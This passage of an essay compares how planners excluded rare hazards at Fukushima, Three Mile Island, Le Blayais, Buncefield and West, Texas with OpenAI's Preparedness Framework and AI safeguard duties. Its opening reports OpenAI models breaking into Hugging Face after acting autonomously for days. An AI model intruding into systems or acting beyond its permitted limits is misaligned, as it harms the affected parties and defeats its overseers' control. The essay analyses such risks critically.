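In April 2026 OpenAI again found no evidence that its latest model, GPT-5.5, had the autonomy to cause such harm. It cited the substitute tests and the model's difficulty pursuing goals coherently over long periods. Three months later, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face after reportedly working on their own for days. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quoted the Midas Project's founder asking "where are the safeguards now". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, accepted that the framework required safeguards for Astra even inside the company, because of its cyber capabilities and ability to act autonomously.

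The nuclear rules avoid this difficulty by requiring an owner to assume that the generators have failed and show what happens next. OpenAI's duty started only after someone found that a model had a certain ability, which the company had no reliable way of detecting. A closer equivalent of the blackout rule would require a developer to assume that any model rated High for cyberattacks can also act alone for days, unless the developer can show otherwise.

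OpenAI has since moved in this direction. In its September 2026 guidelines on safety cases, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. This duty would apply whatever the category of risk. OpenAI was still developing a framework to put it into practice.

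### What lighter duties cost

Reactor owners object that modest requirements add up. The American nuclear industry put the cost of its safety upgrades after Fukushima at about $4 billion, or roughly $40 million for each of about 100 reactors. If the upgrades prevent one accident in 100,000 reactor-years, and such an accident would cost $200 billion, the benefit is $2 million per reactor per year, and the upgrades pay for themselves in 20 years. If they prevent only one accident in a million reactor-years, the benefit over 20 years is $4 million per reactor, a tenth of the cost.

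The calculation shows a weakness in the third view as well as in the spending. A regulator who must justify each lighter duty by cost and benefit needs the same uncertain frequency estimate that made exclusion doubtful. The NRC avoided this problem for FLEX by treating it as necessary for adequate protection. It could not do so for every scenario without restoring the unlimited demands that led to the design basis.

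Cost is a serious objection to full safeguards for AI but a weaker one to lighter duties. The monitoring OpenAI adopted in August 2026 added computing costs. The company also paused about two weeks of training and, Axios reported, kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold. Repeating a persuasion test before each major release would cost far less, and OpenAI already had such tests in 2024. Acting on a bad result would be the expensive part, and a developer could decide in advance what that would involve.

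### A place to park risks

Critics also suspect that a middle tier makes it easier to demote a risk. The blogger thezvi complained in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that key risk areas were being "downgraded and excluded". OpenAI's 2025 decision to move the risks of nuclear weapons and self-replication to the research list fits that description. Without a middle tier, OpenAI might have kept these risks on the main list, but it might equally have dropped them, as it did persuasion.

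The nuclear record partly supports the critics. The voluntary severe-accident guidelines deteriorated at some plants when nobody was required to check them, while the 1984 and 1988 rules resulted in equipment that inspectors could see and test. This suggests that a lighter duty lasts longer when it produces something an outsider can examine. A commitment to improve threat models is hard to inspect, particularly when the company publishes summaries only "where feasible" and sets no date for deciding whether a risk should move up.

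Even so, listing autonomy gave outsiders a written duty to cite. The Midas Project asked whether OpenAI had met it, and the company had to explain its interpretation in public. Nobody could make a comparable complaint about persuasion under the same framework.

This kind of pressure also depends on which document contains the duty. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to follow their published safety frameworks and can fine them for violations. OpenAI complies with that law through its governance framework, but the research list is in the Preparedness Framework, so the state may find it harder to enforce the duties on that list.

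## Fukushima: how the tsunami and the long blackout were left out

People who defend exclusion assume that planners can tell a rare scenario from one they have merely set aside. The 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi, a six-reactor Japanese plant owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), involved two scenarios that test this assumption. TEPCO had no protection against a tsunami higher than the ground its main buildings stood on, and Japan's regulators had told plant owners that they did not need to plan for a long station blackout.

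### The height of the ground

TEPCO built the plant on a coastal bluff about 35 metres high. It lowered the ground to 10 metres for units 1 to 4, which made it easier to bring in heavy equipment by sea, pump up seawater and lay foundations on rock. The seawater pumps stood at 4 metres. For its first licence in 1966, the company used a design tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height that waves from Chile's 1960 earthquake had reached at the nearby port of Onahama. That left a margin of almost 7 metres for the main buildings but less than 1 metre for the pumps.

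In February 2002 a panel of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a standard method for estimating tsunamis at nuclear plants. Engineers pick the past tsunami that affected the site most and find the fault movement that best explains the marks it left. They then vary the fault's properties in many simulations and design for the highest wave. TEPCO calculated a height of 5.7 metres and modified its equipment to match.

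The simulations allowed for uncertainty about known earthquakes. But the panel had placed no earthquake source off Fukushima along the Japan Trench, where the Pacific plate sinks beneath Japan, because historical records showed no large tsunami from there.

### The government forecast of 2002

Five months later, a government body disagreed. The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, set up after the 1995 Kobe earthquake, forecast that an earthquake like the one that caused a deadly tsunami on the Sanriku coast in 1896 could happen anywhere along the trench from Sanriku, in the north, to Boso, near Tokyo. Its experts counted three such earthquakes in 400 years, in 1611, 1677 and 1896. Treating them as random events, they put the chance of another within 30 years at about 20%:

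P = 1 − e^(−(3/400) × 30) ≈ 0.20

For any 200-kilometre stretch, such as the one off Fukushima, the chance of such an earthquake was about 6% over 30 years, or roughly one earthquake every 500 years. British plants must withstand natural hazards that occur once in 10,000 years, which are 20 times rarer. However, not every such earthquake would have flooded the Fukushima plant.

The Tokyo High Court described weaknesses in the forecast in a 2025 judgment published by the Courts of Japan. The experts were unsure where the 1611 earthquake had started, and a wish to give the public a clear warning influenced some of their discussion. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates disaster planning, would have preferred not to publish a forecast based on so few events, and it had a caution added to the preface. In 2003 the headquarters graded its confidence as A for the earthquake's size but C, or "somewhat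 low", for its location and probability.

Leaving out the doubtful case of 1611 gives two earthquakes in 400 years and lowers the 30-year chance only from 20% to about 14%. It mattered more whether the sea floor off Fukushima could produce such an earthquake at all, and seismologists were divided on this. In 2004 the civil engineers' panel asked six of them to divide their confidence between two views. On average they gave 0.6 to the view that such an earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench and 0.4 to the view that it could happen only where one had happened before.

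In August 2002 the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, which then regulated Japan's reactors, asked TEPCO to calculate the tsunami height that the forecast implied. According to the High Court, a TEPCO engineer resisted for about 40 minutes. The company then proposed to include the forecast in research on tsunami probabilities. The agency did not object, and nobody calculated the height for nearly six years.

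That research produced a first estimate in December 2004. TEPCO's consultants gave the two views equal weight and calculated that a 10-metre wave would reach unit 4 slightly less than once in 100,000 years. Because they averaged the two views, fully accepting the forecast could at most have doubled that frequency. TEPCO commissioned a second analysis in 2009, which used a revised method and new weights and raised the estimate to slightly less than once in 10,000 years. The consultants delivered that report around the end of March 2011, almost three weeks after the tsunami.

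The method of analysis therefore mattered far more than the seismologists' disagreement. Two studies of the same plant differed tenfold, which is a reason to be cautious about using either to exclude a scenario.

### A 15.7-metre wave on paper

In 2006 Japan tightened its seismic guidelines, and the agency told plant owners to recheck their reactors. Plants now had to withstand any tsunami that could reasonably be expected during their working lives, even if extremely rare. TEPCO's civil engineers concluded that they could not leave the forecast out, partly because an expert who would review the results had fully backed it. They asked a subsidiary to model the 1896 earthquake as if it had occurred in the trench off Fukushima, using the civil engineers' own 2002 method.

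The result reached TEPCO in spring 2008:

| Location | Calculated wave height | Ground height |
|---|---|---|
| South side of the site | 15.7 m | 10 m |
| North side of the site | 13.7 m | 13 m |
| Sea front of units 5 and 6 | 10.2 m | 4 m (pumps) |
| Sea front of units 1 to 4 | 9.3 m | 4 m (pumps) |

Water would have come in from the south and stood about 2.6 metres deep beside unit 4.

On 10 June 2008 the engineers briefed Sakae Muto, the new deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division, for more than an hour and a half. They told him that a wall alone would have to rise about 10 metres above the 10-metre-high ground to keep the water out, but that a 3-metre wall might be enough with a breakwater offshore. According to the High Court, Muto asked about the evidence for the earthquake forecast. The engineers answered that it gave no clear grounds for expecting such an earthquake off Fukushima,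 but that nobody could rule one out scientifically.

On 31 July Muto decided to ask the Society of Civil Engineers to study the forecast. TEPCO would complete its safety recheck using the older method and build whatever the society's revised method required. Its staff expected the revision to take about three years. In a paper for other power companies, they conceded that they could not refute the forecast and that no protection could be ready quickly.

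Some staff at the Japan Atomic Power Company, which owned the Tokai Daini plant down the coast, asked why TEPCO was delaying, though their company eventually accepted the plan. The academics whom TEPCO consulted that autumn did not object, and some doubted the forecast. In December another academic told TEPCO it would need positive evidence to ignore a government forecast. No one suggested shutting the reactors down in the meantime.

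At a meeting in February 2009 that TEPCO's president attended, a manager mentioned that some people thought a wave of about 14 metres could come. Nobody asked him who thought so or why. The company reported the 15.7-metre figure to the regulator on 7 March 2011, almost three years after receiving it.

TEPCO also had a calculation for a repeat of the Jogan earthquake of 869, whose sand deposits geologists had been mapping. The calculated wave was below 10 metres, but the usual variations in the fault model would probably have added 20 to 30%, which could have taken it above ground level at units 1 to 4. The High Court found no evidence that the directors knew about this adjustment.

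### The blackout that nobody had to plan for

Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, which wrote the guides for reviewing reactor designs, explicitly excluded the second scenario, a long blackout. It required plants to survive only a short loss of all alternating-current power. In its 1990 guide, it explained that designers need not consider a long one because they could expect repairs to the power lines or the emergency generators. In practice, "short" meant about 30 minutes, while the American rule of 1988 required most plants to cope for four or eight hours.

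The reasoning holds if failures are independent. Suppose crews have a 90% chance of restoring a grid line within eight hours, and the same chance for each of two generators. If the repairs are independent, only one blackout in 1,000 lasts longer than eight hours (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if a flood wrecks all three at once, crews can't repair any of them quickly.

The emergency generators at Fukushima Daiichi were less independent than they looked. Units 1 to 4 had eight. Six were cooled by seawater from pumps on the 4-metre ground. The other two were air-cooled and stood in a separate building, which gave the plant some diversity as well as redundancy. But the air-cooled generators fed their power through switchgear in a basement, as did most of the others. The High Court found that all the alternating-current equipment for these four units, and most of the battery-powered equipment, stood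 on the ground floor or in the basement of buildings on the 10-metre ground. The doors and air intakes had no protection against water. In the court's view, a wave only about one metre above the 10-metre ground could have cut off all power.

TEPCO's other fallback was to borrow power from a neighbouring reactor, which would also have lost its supply in the same flood.

The hypothetical plant with two generators would lose all power once in 100,000 years if the generators failed independently. Adding floods at the rate in TEPCO's second analysis, just under once in 10,000 years, would make blackouts about 11 times as frequent. The blackout guidance was therefore reliable only if the tsunami estimate was, yet different experts had handled the two subjects, and the commission's explanation for the blackout rule did not mention flooding.

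### 11 March 2011 at three plants

The earthquake struck at 2:46 p.m. with a magnitude of 9.0. It ruptured an area of the fault about 450 kilometres long and 200 wide, spanning several sections of the trench that seismologists had mostly treated separately. The three running reactors at Fukushima Daiichi shut down. The shaking cut off grid power, so the emergency generators started. About 50 minutes later, waves of roughly 14 to 15 metres crossed the site from the east as well as the south, and the water stood up to 5.5 metres deep around the main buildings.

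Only one of the plant's 13 emergency generators, at unit 6, still supplied power. Units 1, 2 and 4 also lost their batteries. Unit 3's battery equipment was slightly higher up and kept the unit's cooling system running for about 35 hours. The cores of units 1, 2 and 3 melted, and hydrogen explosions wrecked three reactor buildings. Restoring outside power to the damaged units took more than a week.

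Two other plants on the same coast escaped a meltdown. The heights below are relative to each plant's own sea-level reference, and these references differ by less than a metre.

| Plant | Ground at the main buildings | Wave | Emergency power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima Daiichi, units 1 to 4 | 10 m | 14 to 15 m | All lost |
| Onagawa | 14.8 m, about 13.8 m after the land sank | About 13 m | Some generators lost, one grid line survived |
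| Tokai Daini | About 8 m | About 5.4 m | One of three generators lost |

Onagawa was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi. When its owner, Tohoku Electric, planned the plant around 1970, it estimated a tsunami of only about 3 metres, much the same as TEPCO's estimate. It built on high ground anyway, and a former vice-president, Yanosuke Hirai, is usually credited with insisting on this. The 2002 method later gave 13.6 metres at Onagawa, because the simulations could draw on the Sanriku coast's history of great tsunamis. The same method gave 5.7 metres at Fukushima, which had no such history. Onagawa was built high enough to withstand a tsunami four times the original estimate, although the 2011 tsunami came within a metre of the height of the site.

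Tokai Daini came close to losing all three of its backup generators. Its owner had raised the wall around the seawater pumps from 4.9 to 6.1 metres after Ibaraki Prefecture published a new tsunami map in 2007. Workers had not finished sealing one section when the tsunami hit, and water entering there disabled the pump that cooled one generator. The other two generators ran until outside power returned about two days later. The wave reached 5.4 metres and would probably have flooded all three pumps if the old wall had still been in place.

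The prefecture's map relied on the 1677 and 1896 earthquakes, not the forecast of an earthquake off Fukushima, so a conventional update was enough to save the pumps. The company had separately built an earth bank and fitted doors and shutters to protect against the larger wave in the forecast. The High Court noted that the doors were not fully watertight and did not accept that the company had believed a disaster was near. The 2011 wave did not reach the main buildings, so it did not test these measures. They still show that an owner could take the forecast seriously enough to do some cheap work, using soil left over from other construction, while the experts were still arguing.

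### What the investigators concluded

NAIIC, an independent commission set up by Japan's parliament, gave the harshest verdict. Its chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the accident "manmade" and wrote that people could and should have foreseen and prevented it. The commission's report (2012) found that TEPCO and the regulator had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power, but that countermeasures were lacking.

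NAIIC criticized the blackout guidance just as strongly. Regulators had told the plant owners that they need not consider a long blackout because it was improbable and other measures were in place, and had then asked the owners to write the justification. An estimate made after the decision does not really test whether the scenario should be excluded. The commission also thought that American measures adopted after the attacks of 11 September 2001, such as portable equipment for plants that lose their normal systems, might have prevented the accident if Japanese regulators had passed them on.

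The government's committee, chaired by the engineer Yotaro Hatamura, reported the same month. It focused less on blame than on how TEPCO and the state had come to believe that a severe accident would not happen. It recommended preparing for disasters with extremely serious consequences whatever their estimated probability. Most critics of probability cut-offs do not go that far, and the committee did not explain how planners should choose which improbable disasters to prepare for.

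In the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) 2015 report, its director general, Yukiya Amano, blamed a widespread assumption in Japan that the country's plants were too safe for such an accident. The report also found that TEPCO had taken no interim measures after its higher tsunami estimates and that the regulator had not pressed it to act promptly. The lack of interim measures is the most useful of the three findings for testing the case for exclusion, because it does not depend on whether the forecast was right. TEPCO could have moved some switchgear or sealed some doors while it waited for the Society of Civil Engineers.

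TEPCO's internal report of June 2012 said the tsunami had been beyond what the company could have expected. In October that year, TEPCO admitted it had avoided stronger measures partly because it feared they would encourage lawsuits and protests against its plants.

### What the courts decided

Japanese courts have mostly ruled the other way, but they were answering a narrower question than the investigators.

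In the first group of cases, which concerned the state, Japan's Supreme Court decided in June 2022, by three votes to one, that the government did not have to compensate evacuees. It did not decide whether officials should have foreseen the tsunami. In *原状回復等請求事件* (2022), the majority reasoned that if the government had ordered TEPCO to act on the forecast, the company would have built a seawall designed for the wave it had calculated in 2008. That wall would have protected mainly the south-eastern side, but the real wave also came over the eastern side, and the water stood about twice as deep as calculated. The majority concluded that the same accident would probably have happened.

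The argument is sound if a seawall was the only likely response. The majority found that before 2011 Japanese practice relied on keeping water off the site, and that nobody had seriously proposed waterproofing buildings as a second line of defence. Defence in depth, as engineers elsewhere understood it, would have required asking what happens if the wall fails.

One member of the majority, Koichi Kusano, asked whether the plant would have survived if the earthquake had been only as large as forecast. He thought it probably would have, because weaker shaking would have left the grid connected and the water would have been shallower. But his reasoning depended on unit 4 having no fuel in its reactor that day because of an inspection, and on unit 3 drawing its outside power through unit 2 because of building work. Kusano wrote that he found this reliance on chance chilling, and that it could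 support a finding that the government had failed in its duty.

The second group of cases concerned TEPCO's managers. JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025) reported that in July 2022 the Tokyo District Court found the government forecast "scientifically credible" and ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13.3 trillion yen. The criminal courts had already acquitted three executives of causing the deaths of 44 people, most of them hospital patients who died during or after the evacuation. On 5 March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and Ichiro Takekuro; the third defendant had died. On 6 June the Tokyo High Court cancelled the 13.3 trillion yen award.

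Both 2025 decisions rest on the holding that a duty to shut down a plant requires a high degree of foreseeability. The prosecutors could not prove that a seawall or other works would have been ready by March 2011, so they argued that the executives should have shut the plant down until the works were finished. The Supreme Court of Japan's *業務上過失致死傷被告事件* (2025) found that the forecast did not show a realistic possibility of a wave above 10 metres, since the body that issued it had given it low confidence grades and other public bodies had not fully adopted it.

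In the shareholders' case, the High Court went further and held that anyone who truly foresaw such a wave would have had to stop the reactors at once, because running them during years of construction would have meant accepting the risk. It rejected the shareholders' argument that TEPCO could have waterproofed the buildings in about two years while the plant kept running. Under this reasoning, the law requires either a shutdown or nothing, with no lesser duties in between.

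A rough calculation shows how much depends on that choice. The High Court put nuclear fuel at 0.4 to 0.6 yen per kilowatt-hour and fuel for thermal power at 6.9 to 11.2 yen. TEPCO's two Fukushima plants, both of which the 2008 wave would have flooded, produced about 66 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so replacing them would have cost some 400 to 700 billion yen a year. The expected loss from the tsunami was much smaller, whichever estimate one uses:

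| Assumed frequency of an accident costing 13.3 trillion yen | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|
| Once in 500 years (every forecast earthquake off Fukushima causes one) | 27 billion yen |
| Once in 10,000 years (TEPCO's second analysis, roughly) | 1.3 billion yen |
| Once in 100,000 years (TEPCO's first analysis, roughly) | 0.13 billion yen |

On financial grounds alone, none of these figures justifies a long shutdown. The highest would justify a large seawall, and even the middle one would justify watertight doors or higher switchgear if they worked and cost a few billion yen. The court asked an all-or-nothing question, so the options with the strongest evidence were easy to miss. The calculation leaves out deaths, lost communities and the public's view of large accidents, which are all reasons to do more.

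Commentators disagree about the threshold for criminal negligence. In Maeda (2025), *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定*, a law professor defends the acquittals because criminal negligence requires more than a vague sense of danger. He compares the case with the 2005 Amagasaki derailment, which killed 106 passengers. The Supreme Court acquitted railway executives in that case, although they knew in general terms that a train taking a curve too fast could overturn. In *News Watch*, the Japanese anti-nuclear group CNIC accuses the High Court of using the government's pro-nuclear energy plan to excuse the directors. Maeda's argument is a good reason not to imprison people, but it has little bearing on what a regulator should demand, because a regulator does not need proof beyond reasonable doubt to require safety measures such as better doors.

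Judge Kusano, who also sat on the criminal case, argued that TEPCO had been obliged to report its 2008 calculation promptly, and that if it had done so and the government had then ordered improvements, the reactors would have had to stop by their next regular inspections, at most 13 months later. The High Court wrote that directors should face a stricter test of foreseeability from now on, and that owners must not anticipate future tsunamis the way they did before the accident.

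Later rulings have followed the same pattern. In January 2024 another Tokyo High Court panel held that the state could not have foreseen a wave higher than the site from a repeat of the Jogan earthquake, according to the Japanese Ministry of Justice's *福島第一原発事故損害賠償請求控訴、同附帯控訴事件* (2024). MEXT's *前回審査会（第69回）以降に判決のあった訴訟について* (2026) records that the Supreme Court made that judgment and seven others final on 22 January 2026. On 2 September 2026 the Osaka District Court again cleared the state but ordered TEPCO to pay some evacuees about 90 million yen in total, out of 2.9 billion claimed, according to Zhang's *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者* (2026). Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026) reported that the Sendai High Court ordered TEPCO to make further payments in October. More than 22,600 people were still living as evacuees in May 2026. Japanese law makes a reactor's owner liable for nuclear damage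 whether or not it was at fault, so the court-ordered payments do not show that TEPCO was negligent.

### Unforeseeable, or foreseen and set aside

People who call the tsunami unforeseeable usually mean the earthquake, and they have a strong case, since neither the civil engineers nor the government's forecasters had expected a magnitude 9 earthquake there. Those who say that TEPCO foresaw the tsunami and set it aside usually mean any wave above 10 metres. Their case is also strong, because the company had calculated such a wave, could not refute the calculation and left the plant as it was. Whether a wave could exceed 10 metres matters more for the plant's safety, and the High Court held that the relevant wave was any that rose even slightly above the ground.

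TEPCO's 2008 decision to ask a professional society to examine the disputed tsunami forecast looks worse in hindsight. Such referrals are normal, and this one had a rough timetable. TEPCO's engineers wanted to include the forecast mainly to pass the review, and none of them thought a wave was imminent. But the referral only settled when TEPCO would find out whether the forecast was sound, and in practice TEPCO took it to mean that the plant was safe enough until then.

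Planners left out different things for different reasons:

| What planners left out | Kind of exclusion |
|---|---|
| A magnitude 9 earthquake across several sections of the trench | Unforeseen |
| Any wave above 3.1 m in the 1966 design | Unforeseen, after a narrow search of the record |
| The 15.7 m wave, from 2008 | Analysed only, with no duty to act on the result |
| A long station blackout | Too unlikely, on the assumption that repairs would be quick |
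| An earthquake off Fukushima, in the government's general disaster plans | Out of scope |

In 2006 a committee of the Central Disaster Management Council, which plans for disasters across Japan, left the earthquake off Fukushima out of its work, over the objections of some members. The shareholders argued that it did so to concentrate a limited budget on earthquakes known to have happened. The High Court replied that, whatever the reason, the omission counted to some degree against the forecast's reliability. This gave the omission more influence than it deserved, because the court was using a decision about the scope of planning for towns and harbours as evidence of how likely the hazard was at a nuclear plant.

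Neither TEPCO nor the agency excluded the 15.7-metre wave because its frequency fell below a stated limit. A graph in the June 2008 briefing showed a wave higher than the 13-metre ground level at unit 6 occurring between once in 100,000 and once in a million years, but Japan did not use probabilities to judge tsunami safety, and the High Court considered the probabilistic method too immature to rely on. A frequency limit might not have put the wave in the design basis either. Both of TEPCO's estimates for even a 10-metre wave were below once in 10,000 years, though the second was only just below.

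Under the American NEI 18-04 method, though, both estimates fall in the band of events that are beyond the design basis but still need analysis. So even someone who fully trusted TEPCO's numbers would have had a reason to ask what would happen to the plant if its basement flooded.

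## Other excluded scenarios that happened, and how often

Planners at Fukushima did not account for a high tsunami or a long blackout, but one accident isn't enough to show what usually goes wrong. Four other accidents, at two nuclear plants, a fuel depot and a fertiliser store, followed from different omissions.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

In the 1970s American engineers built their safety analysis of reactors around a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that regulators and the industry had developed a "preoccupation" with such breaks, and believed that if a plant could control a large break, they didn't need to worry about analysing lesser accidents.

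A large break empties the cooling system so fast that equipment has to respond automatically, but a small leak can develop over hours, and the outcome may depend on whether the operators understand what is happening.

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam system of Three Mile Island's second reactor stopped. The reactor shut down as designed, and a relief valve opened to let off pressure but stuck open. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators cut back the flow because their instruments seemed to show too much water in the system. Still unaware of the leak, they switched off the main cooling pumps when these began to vibrate. About half of the fuel melted, according to NEI's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, an industry account. The containment held, and little radioactive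 material escaped.

Kemeny's panel agreed that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but it did not think their mistake explained much. Their training had paid little attention to serious accidents, and the written procedures were so confusing that they could be read as supporting what the operators did. Thirteen months before the accident, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's supplier, had written a memo about a similar accident in which operators had also turned off the emergency cooling by mistake. He urged the company to send out clear instructions, but it did not.

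The large break was also a poor guide to hydrogen, which forms when overheated fuel reacts with steam. During licensing, the plant's owner and the NRC had agreed that hydrogen in the containment would not be significant for weeks after a large break. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the people managing the accident were unprepared for the large amount that formed in the first 10 hours.

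The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) had already listed small breaks like this one, in two size ranges, among the dominant accident sequences for pressurised-water reactors, and its estimates allowed for operator error. People who worked on licensing tended to assume that operators would help. Roger Mattson, an NRC official, told Kemeny's panel of a "mindset" in which the operator was "a force for good", so that leaving operators out of an analysis seemed cautious.

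The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the NRC could also postpone resolving a known safety problem by labelling it "generic", meaning that it applied to several plants. The agency could then license an individual plant without resolving the problem.

After the accident, the NRC required better training and clearer control-room instruments, and the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect its members' plants. Emergency procedures now start from symptoms, such as falling pressure, so operators can act before they know which accident is happening, which protects against some accidents that nobody listed in advance.

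### Le Blayais, 1999

The Le Blayais nuclear plant has four reactors on the Gironde estuary in south-western France. To set the flood it had to withstand, engineers added a storm surge expected once in 1,000 years to the highest astronomical tide. They did not at first consider high waves on top of that water level (Vial and Rebour, 2007, *Results of the Reassessment of the Protection of French Nuclear Power Plants*).

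The experts who discussed the French rule before 1984 accepted that the country's data could not support estimates for events rarer than once in 1,000 years. The rule therefore combined an extreme event with a rare one, on the assumption that the two together would be rarer still, but without an estimate of how rare.

The choice of combinations matters for surge and waves because the wind that pushes up the sea also raises the waves. If a once-in-1,000-years surge and once-in-100-years waves were independent, both would occur in the same year once in 100,000 years, and on the same day once in about 36 million years. If every such surge brought such waves, the two would coincide once in 1,000 years.

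On the evening of 27 December 1999, a storm with winds of 180 to 200 kilometres an hour drove waves of 1.5 to 2 metres over the plant's dyke. About 100,000 cubic metres of water flooded the area around units 1 and 2. The water entered cable trenches through covers that were not watertight, flowed into underground galleries, burst open a fire door there, and reached the basements of both units' fuel buildings.

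Those basements contained the low-pressure emergency cooling pumps and the pumps that spray water inside the containment. Each unit had two of each kind, so that one could fail without harm. Électricité de France (EDF), the plant's owner, considered all of them unavailable. Unit 1 also lost one of its two pairs of service-water pumps, which carry heat away from the plant. The other pair was enough, because any one of the four pumps could do the whole job.

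No cooling pipe broke that night, so the reactors did not need the flooded emergency pumps. The flood was rated level 2 on the seven-level international scale for nuclear events, according to OPECST's *Monitoring safety and security in nuclear installations*, a French parliamentary publication. Floodwater and fallen trees also blocked the roads until about 2 a.m., so extra staff, a layer of protection that engineers seldom include in diagrams, could not reach the site.

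EDF already knew the dyke was too low. In the late 1990s it had decided to raise the estuary side from 5.2 to 5.7 metres in 2002. The extra half metre might not have stopped waves of that height, and the plan did not address the gaps through which the water entered the buildings.

Afterwards EDF and the French authorities reassessed every nuclear site in the country. They extended the list of flood causes from five to 13, adding wind-driven waves, heavy rain, rising groundwater and burst pipes. They decided which causes to combine mainly by asking whether one could cause another. At coastal sites, engineers must now add once-in-100-years waves to the full design water level. At river sites they add the waves to a slightly lower level, because a river in flood does not make a gale more likely.

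EDF also sealed the underground parts of the essential buildings and prepared for emergencies affecting all of a site's reactors at once. Inspectors from ASN, then the French nuclear regulator, found that staff had mostly followed the new flood instructions in real alerts, although two sites could not produce complete records of their latest alert. Vial and Rebour presented the reassessment at an international workshop on tsunamis in May 2007, a year before TEPCO received its estimate of a 15.7-metre wave.

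### Buncefield, 2005

Buncefield was a large fuel depot on the edge of Hemel Hempstead, north-west of London. Planners had assumed that the worst accident would be a fire in a pool of spilled fuel, contained by the walls around the tanks. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board reported in 2006 that planners had not considered a huge vapour cloud from the tanks "a sufficiently credible scenario" when deciding what could be built nearby. The regulators and the site's operators had considered a cloud forming where road tankers were loaded, but judged it less dangerous to the neighbours than a large pool fire.

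On Sunday 11 December 2005, a pipeline was filling a tank with unleaded petrol. From about 3 a.m. the gauge reading stayed the same, although petrol kept arriving. *Buncefield*, a later official account of the causes, confirmed that the separate high-level switch that should have stopped the flow was not working either. The tank began to overflow at about 5:20. Petrol cascaded down the side, broke into droplets and evaporated, and the vapour flowed over the bund and off the site. At the recorded pumping rates, roughly 400 cubic metres had spilled by 6:01, when the cloud exploded.

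The fire engulfed more than 20 tanks. *Buncefield 20 years on* (2025), from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, calls the explosion the country's largest in peacetime and notes that nobody died. The neighbouring offices were nearly empty before dawn on a Sunday, which helped prevent deaths.

With the values in CCPS's tank example, a level controller that fails once in ten years and an interlock that fails once in 100 demands would let a tank overflow about once in 1,000 years. If the interlock didn't work at all, the tank would overflow once in ten years. Planners who dismiss the overflow as not credible are therefore relying on someone to keep testing the interlock.

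Planners who had included a vapour cloud explosion would still have underestimated its force. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board found that a method then in use predicted blast pressures of 20 to 50 millibars in the open car parks beside the depot, whereas investigators estimated the actual pressures at 700 to 1,000. Its *Explosion Mechanism Advisory Group report* (2007) concluded that no hazard assessment of the depot would have anticipated so severe an explosion. The group could not find one scenario that explained all the damage, but it suspected that trees and undergrowth along a lane had helped to speed up the flame.

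Several safeguards also failed together. Bunds hold liquid, but vapour flows over them. The fire pumps for the whole site were in a building next to the overflowing tank. Vapour probably entered the building and exploded there, so the site lost its fire-fighting system when it was needed.

At first the Board accepted the industry's view that the Buncefield explosion was unprecedented. It then learned that other large petrol vapour clouds had exploded, and its initial report listed seven somewhat similar incidents. Nobody seems to have investigated those thoroughly, so it is unclear how closely they resembled Buncefield. Tugnoli and colleagues' rule about scenarios seen at least twice works only if somebody records the earlier accidents and shares the records.

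The regulators inspected similar depots and warned their operators about the type of switch used at Buncefield. HSE's *Revised land use planning arrangements around large scale petroleum depots* presented two options for advising on new buildings near such sites, both more restrictive than before. HSE's *Response to the Buncefield incident* lists, among other research, a review of how companies had used layers of protection analysis for overfilled tanks.

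### West, Texas, 2013

On 17 April 2013 a fire broke out in a fertiliser store in West, a small town in Texas. About 20 minutes later, roughly 30 tons of ammonium nitrate exploded, killing 15 people, most of them firefighters and other responders, and injuring more than 260. The town had allowed a nursing home, an apartment block and schools to stand near the site.

Neither OSHA's list of highly hazardous chemicals nor the EPA's list included ammonium nitrate. The West Fertilizer Company had filed a risk plan with the EPA because it also stored ammonia, a toxic gas, so the plan's worst-case scenario was an ammonia leak. The ammonia did not bring the site under OSHA's process safety rule, because OSHA exempted retailers, including companies that sold mostly to farmers. An older OSHA rule covered ammonium nitrate storage but did not require a hazard analysis.

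The danger was well known. A cargo of ammonium nitrate had exploded in Texas City in 1947, killing nearly 600 people, and a stockpile had exploded in the French city of Toulouse in 2001, killing about 30. But the lists covered other substances, mainly toxic and flammable ones and certain unstable ones.

President Obama ordered federal agencies to review their chemical safety rules that August. In 2015 Texas passed a law that gave fire marshals more power to inspect ammonium nitrate storage sites. The EPA tightened its programme in 2017 but still left ammonium nitrate off the list. In 2016 the federal agency that investigates arson concluded that somebody had set the fire deliberately, but the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated separately, did not settle on a cause. If it was arson, an estimate based on accidental fires would also have been too low.

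### What kind of exclusion failed

| Accident | What planners had assumed | Kind of exclusion | Frequency estimated for what happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Protection against the largest break covers small leaks | Analysed only | Yes, in 1975, but few acted on it |
| Le Blayais | Tide and surge decide the flood level | Unforeseen combination | Only for the surge |
| Buncefield | The worst accident is a pool fire | Judged not credible | Apparently not |
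| West | The listed substances are the ones that need a plan | Out of scope | Apparently not |

None of the four accidents appears to have been simple bad luck, in which someone estimated the frequency correctly and excluded the accident because it fell below a cut-off. Three Mile Island comes closest, because the AEC had dismissed all Class 9 accidents as too improbable, but Rasmussen's team had contradicted that judgement four years before the accident.

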